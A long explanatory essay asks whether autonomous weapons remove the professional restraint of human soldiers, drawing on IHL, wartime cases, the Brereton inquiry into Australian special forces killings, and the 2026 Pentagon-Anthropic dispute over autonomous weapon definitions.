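# Does removing human combatants remove professional restraint on violence?

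## What professional restraint is and what delegation would remove

Combatants exercise professional restraint when they deliberately limit violence because of the norms of the military profession. Soldiers learn those norms from the law of war, training and the people they serve beside. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, so using one moves the choice of whom to kill away from the soldiers who hold the norms. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programs under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

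On December 20, 1943, the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with an American B-17 bomber over northern Germany. Gunfire had torn the aircraft open, and through the holes Stigler could see the crew tending their wounded. Instead of shooting, he flew beside the bomber as far as the North Sea and let it go. He kept quiet about it because a court martial could have sentenced him to death. Adam Makos and Larry Alexander tell the story in *A Higher Call* (2012), drawing on interviews with Stigler and the bomber's pilot, Charlie Brown. Stigler explained that a commander had once forbidden his pilots to fire on men in parachutes, and that the crew of the crippled bomber seemed no different to him.

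Stigler had ammunition, a duty to attack and a target that the law of war generally allowed him to destroy, but a rule he had learned from another officer held him back. One man's story, told decades later, cannot show how often such rules hold anyone back, but it makes the problem concrete. If a machine had been flying the plane, would anything have stopped it from firing? More generally, does letting machines choose targets remove a real check on atrocity, and can anything else replace that check?

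### What counts as restraint

The most useful definition of restraint comes from *The Roots of Restraint in War*, Terry and McQuinn's 2018 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC): "behaviour that indicates deliberate actions to limit the use of violence". Terry and McQuinn judge restraint by the standards of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.

Three rules form the core of IHL on attacks, and the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets them out:

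- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected.

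Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition truck parked beside a clinic. The principle of distinction permits an attack on the truck. Under proportionality, the commander must weigh the patients who would probably die against the military advantage of destroying the truck, and no formula determines how many deaths would be "excessive". Under the principle of precautions, the commander must also consider waiting until the truck drives off. Someone has to make each of these judgments for a particular place and time.

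Armed forces also issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how their members may use force and are often stricter than IHL. In 2009 the NATO commander in Afghanistan, Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses even where the law would have permitted them. Terry and McQuinn describe this stricter standard, known as "courageous restraint", and explain that it was based on the view that lawful civilian deaths can still defeat the purpose of a campaign. They cite survey research in Afghanistan that found that harm done by the NATO-led force raised support for the Taliban, but harm done by the Taliban did not raise support for the NATO-led force.

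Firing would probably have been lawful under IHL, so Stigler's decision not to fire shows that professional norms can be stricter than the law. They can also be more permissive, as when a unit's unwritten customs excuse what the law forbids.

### Why it is hard to observe

Restraint is harder to study than atrocity, which leaves bodies, witnesses and sometimes a trial, because the researcher has to show that violence could have happened but did not. In *Behind the scenes*, their account of how they planned the study, Terry and McQuinn credit two American social scientists with a way around this problem, which is to look for cases where expected violence did not occur. Scott Straus asked why violence grew into genocide in Rwanda but not in Côte d'Ivoire. Elisabeth Wood asked why the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army in Sri Lanka, rarely committed rape even though they used other forms of extreme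 violence against civilians.

Each comparison depends on the benchmark. Straus compared one country with a similar one, and Wood compared one form of violence with others by the same group. James Ron, writing on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, used past conduct as the benchmark and coined the phrase "savage restraint" for a force that does terrible things but stops short of the worst it could have done. The same force may look restrained by one benchmark and brutal by another, which is a good reason to use IHL as a fixed standard.

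Violence may also fall for reasons unrelated to norms, such as desertion, weapons shortages or the rainy season. Terry and McQuinn do not count such declines as genuine restraint, and they warn that comparisons between groups must allow for differences in size, capability and terrain.

The reason for restraint can remain uncertain even in a leading example of it. In April 2017 three armed forces fought over Kodok, a town in South Sudan. The ICRC had warning of the attack, evacuated the hospital's staff and patients, and padlocked its wooden doors. Fighters looted the entire town, including the ICRC's own compound, but when the staff returned the padlocks were still in place and only items from the hospital's outer compound were missing. The ICRC had asked contacts at several levels of each command to spare the hospital, and had talked with them about humanitarian norms for years. Yet the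 same approach had failed to protect hospitals elsewhere in the country. After further analysis, the ICRC concluded that commanders ordered the hospital's protection in large part because they wanted the population to stay.

Kodok is a case of restraint under the study's definition, since people deliberately limited violence. It is a weak case of *professional* restraint, because the fighters were following an order that apparently served an interest. To credit military norms with saving lives, one has to rule out explanations like this one and be careful with testimony. Terry and McQuinn remark that armed groups are easier to interview about their good behavior than about their bad behavior, which helps researchers but gives the groups a chance to flatter themselves.

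### Opportunistic and ordered violence

Unlawful violence by a force can be opportunistic or ordered. Opportunistic violence is committed by members without orders, such as looting, rape or the killing of a prisoner in revenge. Ordered violence is directed by commanders or governments as policy. Wood uses "policy" for violence that leaders order and "practice" for violence that they tolerate without ordering. The second term matters because it recognizes that commanders can have a role in violence they did not order. A sergeant who burns a house on a whim may be doing something that his superiors have let pass many times.

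Researchers can often tell the two apart by their pattern. Wood and Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín record the type of violence, its targets, its frequency and the technique. In northern Iraq, for example, the Islamic State group repeatedly used slavery to commit sexual violence against Yazidi women and girls, a regularity that would be hard to attribute to individual misconduct.

Professional norms can lead a soldier to refuse to join in opportunistic violence, or to stop or report a comrade who commits it. To restrain ordered violence, they have to lead the soldier to disobey, which is harder and more dangerous. Any claim that military norms "prevent atrocities" should specify whether it means opportunistic or ordered ones.

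### Restraint and reluctance

Many people are reluctant to kill, but that reluctance is not professional restraint. In "Looking Back on the Spanish War", George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described not shooting an enemy soldier who was running along a parapet and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, he wrote, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. He also admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench. His reasons were sympathy, lack of skill and concern for his own safety, none of which is a rule of soldiering.

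The best-known evidence on soldiers' reluctance to fire comes from the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a given engagement. Other historians dispute the figure. Roger Spiller examined its basis in the 1980s and found no sign that Marshall had systematically collected the data.

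Whatever the true number, reluctance to kill does not distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate targets. A soldier who cannot bring himself to shoot spares the enemy machine-gunner along with the child, while a soldier exercising professional restraint fires at the gunner and not at the child. Armies work to train reluctance away and, in principle, to instill the norms of professional restraint. A machine has neither the reluctance nor the norms, so people who worry about delegation may be worrying about the loss of either one. The argument examined here concerns the norms.

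### Where the human choice sits

Delegating force means transferring the choice of whom to attack, or the attack itself, from combatants to a machine and to the people who design and configure it. Most cases fit one of four arrangements, which differ in how much they delegate.

With a rifle, the same soldier sees the target, judges it and pulls the trigger. The soldier can change their mind until the last moment, and comrades are usually near enough to influence the decision, for better or worse.

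A remote drone crew watches the battlefield through a camera from far away, often from another country, but its members still decide whether to fire. Terry and McQuinn say that this detachment makes it easier to dehumanize the enemy, and they quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who warned that distance-enhancing weapons may weaken the informal norms that limit violence. They did not test this. Their research covered Australian and Philippine soldiers and six non-state groups, not drone crews.

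A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who must approve the attack. US Central Command used one, the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, and Lauren Kahn write that these systems are used when staffs select targets, after leaders have decided to start an operation and before operators use weapons. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the systems are not weapons because humans decide whether to proceed, though those humans choose from options the software has put forward.

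With an autonomous weapon, the last human choice comes before the machine has found its target. Someone decides to activate it in a certain area for a certain time, and may never see the person it kills.

Real systems do not always fit these categories. The same weapon may have an autonomous mode and a mode in which a person picks the target, and staffs can pass a software-proposed target to a partly autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn therefore prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. That is sensible for regulating weapons, but for the question of restraint it is more useful to know who could still have refused and how much that person knew at the time.

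### The Pentagon's definition and the dispute over it

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but judged the definition otherwise unchanged.

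The definition includes Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon Systems, which have been in service since the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve each attack, as many readers assume. The weapon must also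 keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and must break off or ask for further input if it cannot. So the Pentagon still requires human judgment but lets people exercise it earlier, when they decide the conditions of launch rather than when the weapon engages each target.

In 2026 this wording became part of a public dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop the exceptions in its terms for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

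The company and the Pentagon defined autonomous weapons differently. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". By that description, a naval gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it, arguably falls outside the exception, but the Pentagon's definition counts it as an autonomous weapon. Horowitz and Kahn think this difference partly caused the rupture. In their view, people who argue about autonomous weapons may have in mind anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that selects and kills people without human input.

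Clearer terms would not have settled everything, though. Amodei gave two reasons for the refusal: today's AI models are not reliable enough, and without proper oversight such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". The first reason may weaken as the technology improves. The second is a claim about professional restraint, which clearer definitions would not resolve.

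The definition may soon change. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Below, "autonomous weapon" has the Pentagon's 2023 meaning, and the text notes where a supervising operator can still stop an attack.

### The argument in four premises

Amodei's sentence contains an argument with four parts, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. All four must be true to support the conclusion that delegation removes a check on atrocity that nothing else provides. Even then, atrocities would not necessarily increase, because machines might commit fewer of the crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative.

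1. *Professional norms have reduced atrocities.* This would be refuted if forces with strong professional norms turned out to harm civilians unlawfully as often as comparable forces without them.
2. *The norms work through the people who use force.* This would be refuted if the restraint came from elsewhere, for instance from commanders' orders and lawyers' advice, whatever the person at the trigger believed.
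3. *Delegation takes those people out of the decision.* This would be refuted if the people who launch and supervise the machines kept enough knowledge, time and authority to refuse an unlawful attack as a soldier on the spot can.
4. *Nothing of equal strength replaces them.* This would be refuted by a substitute, whether software, company policy or military procedure, that prevented at least as many unlawful attacks under the conditions of real combat.

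## Military honor and unit loyalty: what they forbid and what they excuse

People who believe that professional norms have reduced atrocities are often thinking of military honor, a code by which soldiers judge their own and each other's worth, partly by whom they refuse to harm. A soldier who holds this code and kills a prisoner loses self-respect and the respect of comrades who share it, even if no prosecutor ever learns of the killing.

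The British historian John Keegan thought nothing could replace honor in battle. In a 1995 essay for the *Times Literary Supplement*, he explained that there are no judges and "no policemen at the place where death is done in combat". A soldier's conscience and comrades are present during the fighting, whereas a court can act only on what someone reports, usually long afterward, and the threat of a trial means little to a soldier who may die the same afternoon.

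Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer who traveled with Red Cross delegates in the 1990s, makes a similar argument in *The Warrior's Honor* (1998). Many of the fighters the delegates met had never read the Geneva Conventions, so the delegates appealed to local traditions of how a warrior should behave. Ignatieff observes that warriors in most cultures have distinguished combatants from noncombatants and had rules about prisoners and the wounded. He argues that the decisive restraint on the battlefield is the fighter's own idea of what is honorable to do with a weapon. He worries most about wars in which militias and armed teenagers fight without any idea of honor.

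In *Obeying Orders* (1999), the legal scholar Mark Osiel bases his theory of honor on Aristotle, who held that people become brave or just through practice, until acting well is part of their character and they can judge what a new situation requires. Osiel treats restraint as a virtue of this kind that belongs to the soldier's role. An officer who has acquired it spares prisoners, just as he stays at his post under fire, because that is what good officers do. Osiel wants the law to build on soldiers' own ideas of honorable conduct rather than be replaced by them, since soldiers will hold more firmly to a standard they regard as theirs. The theory depends on young soldiers having good examples to follow.

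Shannon French, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, asked her students whether "warrior" meant the same as "killer" or "murderer", and they needed a code to explain the difference. In *The Code of the Warrior* (2003) she compares the codes of warriors ranging from Homer's Greeks to the samurai. She argues that a code protects the warriors who keep it as well as the people they spare, because it lets them kill in war without seeing themselves as murderers. She draws on the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American Vietnam veterans and came to believe that they could not recover without restoring honor to the enemy they had fought. On this view soldiers have a selfish reason for restraint, which should make them more reliably restrained than sympathy alone would. Some codes also require warriors to share the danger, and it is doubtful whether anyone who kills from safety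 can meet that requirement.

### Soldiers who would not shoot

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected five cases of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and would not shoot. In one, Orwell did not shoot a man who was running with his trousers in his hands. The other four cases come from the two world wars.

- The poet Wilfred Owen described a lone German who ran toward a line of British rifles with his head down. Nobody offered to shoot him, because he looked too funny.
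- Robert Graves, sniping on the Western Front, saw a German taking a bath behind the enemy lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who was the better shot. The sergeant killed the man. Graves had not stayed to watch.
- At Anzio in 1944 a German wandered across the British line of fire at dawn, apparently enjoying the spring weather. One of Raleigh Trevelyan's men asked whether to kill him. Trevelyan told the man to scare him away.
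- The Italian officer Emilio Lussu had a clear shot at a young Austrian officer who was lighting a cigarette. Lussu decided that leading men in an attack was war but that picking out one man and shooting him was assassination. He asked his corporal whether he would do it, and the corporal said no.

The law allowed all of these shots. An enemy soldier remains a lawful target while bathing or smoking, unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Walzer argues that soldiers may kill each other because each is a fighter and a threat. He explains the reluctance to shoot by saying that the targets had, for a moment, stopped looking like fighters, and the soldiers aiming at them saw people like themselves, with the same right to live.

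Only some of the cases involve honor. Owen's men were amused, and Orwell felt sympathy. Lussu applied a standard of conduct that distinguished a soldier from an assassin, and his corporal shared it. Trevelyan's case depended on rank, because the man with the rifle was ready to do whatever his officer decided. Graves's scruple kept him from firing but did nothing for the German. Honor of that kind concerns what the soldier becomes by firing, so it can be satisfied if somebody else fires. All five cases come from the soldiers' own writings, and Walzer chose them to illustrate a moral point, so they are not evidence of how often soldiers held back.

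### Whom honor protects

Ignatieff concedes that warriors' codes usually covered some people and excluded others. Christian knights owed chivalry to other Christians but could treat infidels as they liked. Protection also depended on rank. At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V feared a new French attack and ordered his army to kill its prisoners, many of them noblemen. In *The Face of Battle* (1976), Keegan describes how the English men-at-arms balked and Henry gave the job to an esquire and two hundred common-born archers. The knights' code may have stopped them from butchering captives of their own class, but they also stood to lose a fortune in ransoms. Their refusal saved few of the captives the archers reached.

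The German army of the Second World War is a harder case, because its officers prided themselves on honor and discipline. German soldiers carried ten rules of conduct in their paybooks. The rules required them to fight chivalrously, described cruelty as unworthy of a German soldier, and forbade killing an enemy who surrendered. On March 30, 1941, Hitler met with his senior commanders to discuss the coming war against the Soviet Union. According to the diary of the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, he asked them to abandon the idea of comradeship between soldiers, saying that a Communist was no comrade before or after the battle. The high command then ordered troops to shoot captured Soviet political officers and largely exempted soldiers from prosecution for crimes against Soviet civilians.

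The historian Christian Streit estimates that about 3.3 million of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers captured by the Germans died, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. Fewer than 4 percent of British and American prisoners died in German captivity. The same army held both groups under the same ten rules of conduct, but its leaders had placed the Soviet prisoners outside that code.

In *Hitler's Army* (1991), the historian Omer Bartov describes an army that enforced strict discipline, executing well over ten thousand of its own men, mainly for offenses such as desertion, while it let soldiers on the eastern front rob and kill civilians. He argues that the license to brutalize the enemy helped soldiers put up with their own officers' harshness.

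A few officers did act on the older code. Johannes Blaskowitz, the army's commander in occupied Poland, protested in writing against murders of Poles and Jews by the SS and police, and reported that his soldiers found the killings repulsive. Hitler scoffed at the complaint, Blaskowitz lost his post in 1940, and the killings continued. His honor led him to object to ordered violence, but he could not stop it, and most of his fellow generals did not join him.

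Men can also commit mass murder without any warrior code. In *Ordinary Men* (1992) Christopher Browning reconstructed the record of Reserve Police Battalion 101 from statements its members gave to West German prosecutors in the 1960s. The policemen were mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, too old for the army. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish town of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward. Others dropped out during the day, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to shoot avoided doing so. The rest killed about 1,500 people. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

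Trapp's offer makes fear of punishment a poor explanation for the killing. Browning attributes much of it to conformity, since a man who stepped out left the worst of the work to his comrades. Most who stepped out said they were too weak to shoot, and hardly any claimed to be too good for it, so their refusals did not challenge the idea that shooting was tough. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), concluded that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing right. Browning accepts that years of propaganda had made the victims easier to kill. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ over how far loyalty can lead a man to kill when he does not want to.

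### Loyalty to the unit

Unit loyalty is a soldier's commitment to the people they serve with, above all the small group whose members depend on each other to stay alive. It overlaps with honor because those are usually the people whose respect a soldier most wants. But honor sets a standard that a comrade can violate, while loyalty is to the comrade. The two conflict when a comrade murders a prisoner.

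When the members of a unit despise the murder of prisoners, loyalty helps prevent it, because a soldier who murders a prisoner shames the group and the group can shun him at once. In a unit that tolerates such murders, soldiers face the same pressure not to report them. American military surveys in Iraq found that many soldiers would not report a comrade for such an offense. An Australian inquiry shows in unusual detail how a unit can go from enforcing the rule against murdering prisoners to punishing those who insist on it.

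### The Australian killings in Afghanistan

In March 2016 the head of the Australian Army asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), an independent official, to investigate rumors about the special forces in Afghanistan. A sociologist reviewing their culture had heard stories of illegal killings from insiders who said they had not witnessed any. Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve major general, ran the inquiry until October 2020. He could compel soldiers to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use a witness's answers against that witness. His team interviewed 423 people, some of whom used their training in resisting interrogation against him.

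The published version of IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) is heavily redacted. Brereton found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two more, and that 25 current or former service members had taken part. Most of the victims were prisoners. He classed none of the deaths as a disputable decision in the heat of battle. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the killings happened in 2009 and 2010, but mostly in 2012 and 2013.

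"Credible information" is a much weaker standard than proof of guilt. Brereton compared it to reasonable grounds for a supposition, and he generally required eyewitnesses, corroboration or strong circumstantial evidence to meet it. He examined another 28 incidents in detail and did not find the allegations substantiated. He recommended that the chief of the defense force refer 36 matters, involving 19 people, to the federal police for criminal investigation.

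Every witness understood that soldiers may not kill a prisoner, and the army had trained them extensively on the point, so ignorance of the law does not explain the killings. But some patrols of the Special Air Service Regiment (SASR) had a practice called "blooding", in which the patrol commander, usually a sergeant or corporal, ordered a new soldier to shoot a prisoner as his first kill. The patrol then put a "throwdown" (a pistol, radio or grenade) beside the body to make the dead man look like a fighter, and agreed on a cover story.

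Soldiers probably first used throwdowns to hide things less serious than murder. According to IGADF, they began using them to avoid questions when someone they had shot in good faith turned out to be unarmed. David Whetham, a military ethicist at King's College London who wrote a separate analysis for Brereton, says soldiers also planted evidence on detainees early on, because Coalition rules required the release of many detainees within days unless there was good evidence against them. Once a patrol had a routine for faking evidence and officers had learned not to ask about it, the patrol could use the same routine to cover up a murder.

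Whetham relies on research by the criminologists Harold Grasmick and Donald Green, who found that three things keep people from breaking a law: they believe in it, they expect others to disapprove, and they expect punishment. All three weakened in the patrols. Soldiers who saw captured insurgents return to the fight lost faith in the rules on detention. Their peers came to admire high kill counts, and some kept a tally. One account links the deaths of two prisoners to a wish to raise the tally from 18 to 20. Punishment seemed unlikely because staff officers and military lawyers edited the reports so that every shooting appeared to comply with the rules of engagement.

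Breaking rules did not always lead to cruelty. In one incident, a small child was walking toward an abandoned rocket-propelled grenade. By some accounts, soldiers fired warning shots, which the rules of engagement prohibited, to avoid having to shoot the child. A culture in which soldiers trust their own judgment over the rules can lead to decisions like this one, but also to executions.

Brereton placed most of the responsibility on a small number of patrol commanders. They seem to have wanted to remove suspected insurgents regardless of the law, to initiate newcomers and to outscore other patrols. He wrote that junior troopers saw their patrol commander as a "demigod" who could make or break their careers. Troopers had worked for years to join the regiment and dreaded being called a "lemon", someone who did not do what the patrol expected. Brereton found no evidence that any subordinate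 had objected to or questioned an order to kill unlawfully. These soldiers were far better trained than Browning's policemen but had much the same fear of looking weak.

The killings fall between opportunistic and ordered violence. For the army they were opportunistic, since Brereton found no policy behind them and no knowledge of them among officers at troop level or above. But the trooper who killed a prisoner was following an order from the man whose opinion mattered most to him.

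The patrols had a strong idea of honor. Brereton describes a "warrior culture" in which some soldiers saw themselves as heroes exempt from the ordinary rules, and he contrasts it with the regiment's older tradition of quiet professionalism. Whetham adds that the military gave medals to some men whose conduct it should have punished, and that everyone else learned from this what the institution valued.

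### Who kept quiet, and who did not

Loyalty and secrecy kept the killings hidden. Special forces soldiers have good reasons to guard information and need security clearances for their work, but IGADF reports that they stretched the duty of secrecy to cover crimes. Many witnesses would not speak against their friends even under oath. Some feared for their careers and a few feared violence. Officers contributed from better motives. Their men were risking their lives, and the officers wanted to shield them from investigations they regarded as petty. When village elders, the Red Cross or the Afghan human rights commission complained, staff officers routinely attributed the complaints to Taliban propaganda or a wish for compensation.

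The two accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the knowledge went. Brereton concluded that commanders had neither known of the murders nor been reckless about them, though he held them morally responsible for what happened under their command. Whetham quotes people who said everyone knew which patrols did most of the killing, and he found it hard to blame the lack of oversight on simple lack of interest. Whetham relied on interviews that allowed hearsay, while Brereton applied a legal test to named officers. Both can be right if many people had heard enough to be suspicious and deliberately avoided learning more.

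The unit's structure also mattered. Troop commanders in the SASR were usually on their first tour with the task group, while the patrol commanders under them were veterans who had helped select them. During raids the officers waited on high ground for sound tactical reasons, but they could not see inside the compounds from there. Officers who tried to regain control faced ostracism, often without support from their superiors. When one refused to let his men shoot at "spotters", people suspected of reporting on troop movements, they labeled him unworkable. Whetham notes that no incidents were reported from that deployment.

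The 2nd Commando Regiment is a larger-scale comparison. It fought in the same war and task group, under the same law, but Brereton found no consistent pattern of misconduct in it. He thought the most likely reason was that its officers stayed in practical command of operations, though he acknowledged that he might have had less success in getting commandos to talk.

Some members of the regiment told the sociologist what they had heard, and others eventually told Brereton what they had seen or done. Many of them spoke only after repeated interviews, with legal immunity, years after the war. Professional conscience led these men to expose the killings but had not prevented them.

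### What the courts have done

Australia set up an Office of the Special Investigator in 2021 to take the cases further (TRIAL International, *Oliver Schulz*). In 2023 its investigators and the police charged Oliver Schulz, a former SASR soldier, with the war crime of murder for shooting an Afghan man, Dad Mohammad, in a wheat field in May 2012. A television program had already broadcast helmet-camera footage of the shooting (Rubinsztein-Dunlop, 2025, *Former SAS trooper to be first Australian soldier to face war crime*). Schulz has pleaded not guilty. His trial is unlikely to begin before 2027, partly because national security restrictions have kept much of the evidence from both sides' lawyers (*Australian Accused of Afghanistan War Crime Pleads Not Guilty*, 2025).

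The best-known case concerns Ben Roberts-Smith, a holder of the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery. He sued newspapers that had accused him of murder, and lost. In 2023 the judge found, on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of proof, that he was responsible for several killings, including that of a prisoner with a prosthetic leg, whom he machine-gunned in the back in 2009. His appeals failed. In April 2026 police arrested him on charges of murdering, or ordering the murder of, five unarmed detainees between 2009 and 2012. Prosecutors allege that in one raid he had a prisoner killed to "blood the rookie", and that he placed weapons on the bodies.

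Roberts-Smith denies all of it. In a radio interview in October, he said he had stayed within the laws of armed conflict and had done whatever he could to keep his mates alive, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026). A former defense minister called in to the program to complain about the money spent on "pursuing our war heroes". Neither criminal case has reached a verdict, six years after Brereton reported and more than thirteen after most of the killings. Any soldier who thought in 2012 that he was unlikely to face a court soon was right, which supports Keegan's point about judges and policemen.

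In a similar British case, a public inquiry is examining suspicious deaths during special forces operations in Afghanistan between 2010 and 2013, most of them in raids to detain suspects. *Who Dares, Kills?* (Reid, 2025) describes how the killings came to light partly because people inside the military reported them. One military police investigator alleges that senior officers obstructed the original murder investigation and kept investigators from key evidence (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*). If he is right, some members of the British forces upheld the norm while others with more power defended the regiment's reputation.

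### What limited violence in Israeli units

Brereton's comparison of the two Australian regiments relies on a few units and on the people who were willing to talk. Devorah Manekin, an Israeli political scientist, studied the question more systematically in a 2013 article in *Comparative Political Studies* and a book, *Regular Soldiers, Irregular War* (2020). Her subject is the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, during which Israeli soldiers, many of them conscripts, ran checkpoints, patrolled towns and searched homes.

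Manekin interviewed and surveyed former combatants about what they and their units had done and how those units worked. Because the soldiers served in the same army, under the same law and in the same conflict, differences in their behavior are more likely to come from their units and postings. She separates violence that commanders authorized from opportunistic violence such as looting, beating and humiliating civilians. She also identifies a third type, entrepreneurial violence, which soldiers start themselves to serve what they take to be the army's goals when leaders have been vague about what they want. The Australian patrols that killed prisoners to "clear" the battlefield would fit that description.

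She found that soldiers committed more opportunistic violence the longer they were deployed among civilians. This effect was weaker in small units whose commanders enforced discipline, so their soldiers were less likely to abuse civilians even after long deployments. Sergeants and junior officers therefore mattered a great deal, as they did in Afghanistan, where the worst patrols had the strongest sergeants and the weakest officers.

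This evidence is limited because veterans may forget or conceal what they did, and those who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. Commanders who keep good discipline may also lead units that had better soldiers to begin with. Above all, Manekin's explanation is about control, which keeps soldiers' violence in line with what their leaders want. A well-controlled unit will loot less, but it will also carry out an unlawful policy more reliably, as the German army did in the Soviet Union.

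### The content of the norm

These cases qualify the first premise. The SASR had high standards, intense loyalty and a proud idea of the warrior, so anyone measuring the strength of its professional identity before 2012 would have expected an exceptionally restrained force. Whether a force's norms protect civilians depends less on how strong they are than on whom they cover and which conduct earns other soldiers' respect. A strong code protects prisoners, even when no officer is watching, if soldiers despise killing them. But if soldiers rank each other by kills, a strong code makes murder easier to start and harder to report, and does more harm than a weak one.

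We cannot tell from these cases how often honor has prevented a killing, because restraint leaves so little evidence. To test whether the right norms reduce harm, researchers need evidence from forces where nothing notorious happened, and they need to compare soldiers who were trained in restraint with soldiers who were not.

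## Training and professional identity: the evidence that they reduce harm to civilians

States have a legal duty to teach their troops the law of war, but they may choose how. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law*, an article in the Red Cross's legal journal, traces this freedom to an assumption that spreading knowledge of the law would help prevent violations. Scholars have since concluded that knowledge is not enough. The Australian soldiers whom Brereton investigated knew they were not allowed to kill prisoners. Researchers now ask what makes soldiers act on a rule they know, and whether training can make them more likely to do so.

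### How soldiers take on a norm

Socialization is the process by which people take on a group's norms. Terry and McQuinn distinguish three types, which differ in how deeply the norms take hold. The difference matters when, for example, a soldier guarding a prisoner wants to kill him in revenge.

In Type 0, the soldier calculates. He spares a prisoner because he expects a court martial if he shoots, and he may shoot if he is sure nobody will find out. In Type 1, he conforms because his unit despises men who kill prisoners and he wants to keep its respect. In Type 2, he has adopted the norm against killing prisoners as part of who he is, so killing one seems wrong to him whatever the unit thinks.

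Each type of restraint fails under different conditions. Calculation is weak in combat because, as Keegan pointed out, there are no policemen there. Conformity works without policemen, but it depends on how the unit behaves, and in the Australian patrols it pushed new soldiers toward murder. A norm that a soldier has made his own can survive both a bad unit and the absence of punishment. Stigler, alone in his cockpit, spared the bomber even though he risked a court martial only by sparing it.

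Outside observers can't easily tell which type is at work, since the prisoner survives in every case. The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army that signed a peace agreement with the Colombian government in 2016, illustrates the difficulty. Its leaders filled their fighters' days with drill and political lessons, and wanted them to think of rape as "not who we are" instead of just "against the rules". The available data, though incomplete, suggest that FARC fighters rarely committed rape. But the FARC also punished rape with death, so fear may explain this as much as identity does.

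The FARC's norms were selective too. According to Terry and McQuinn, the FARC committed seven times more massacres of civilians than the ELN, another Colombian guerrilla group, and its greater size does not explain the gap. Its discipline curbed opportunistic violence, and its leaders ordered most of the violence that remained.

### Law, values and the opinion of comrades

The Red Cross used to advise armies to rely on law and discipline. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (2004), a study for the ICRC, Daniel Muñoz-Rojas and Jean-Jacques Frésard emphasized how readily soldiers conform to their group and obey authority. They recommended that armies write international humanitarian law into doctrine and training and punish violations. They also wanted it taught as a legal and political matter rather than a moral one, because they thought moral values shifted with the reasons for a war and the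 way people fought it.

Fourteen years later, Terry and McQuinn kept the older study's advice about doctrine, training and punishment but reversed its advice about values. They found that soldiers responded to the law more when trainers connected it to values the soldiers already held. They also thought the older study was wrong to treat combatants as lacking moral autonomy, since courts do not accept "I was only following orders" as a defense.

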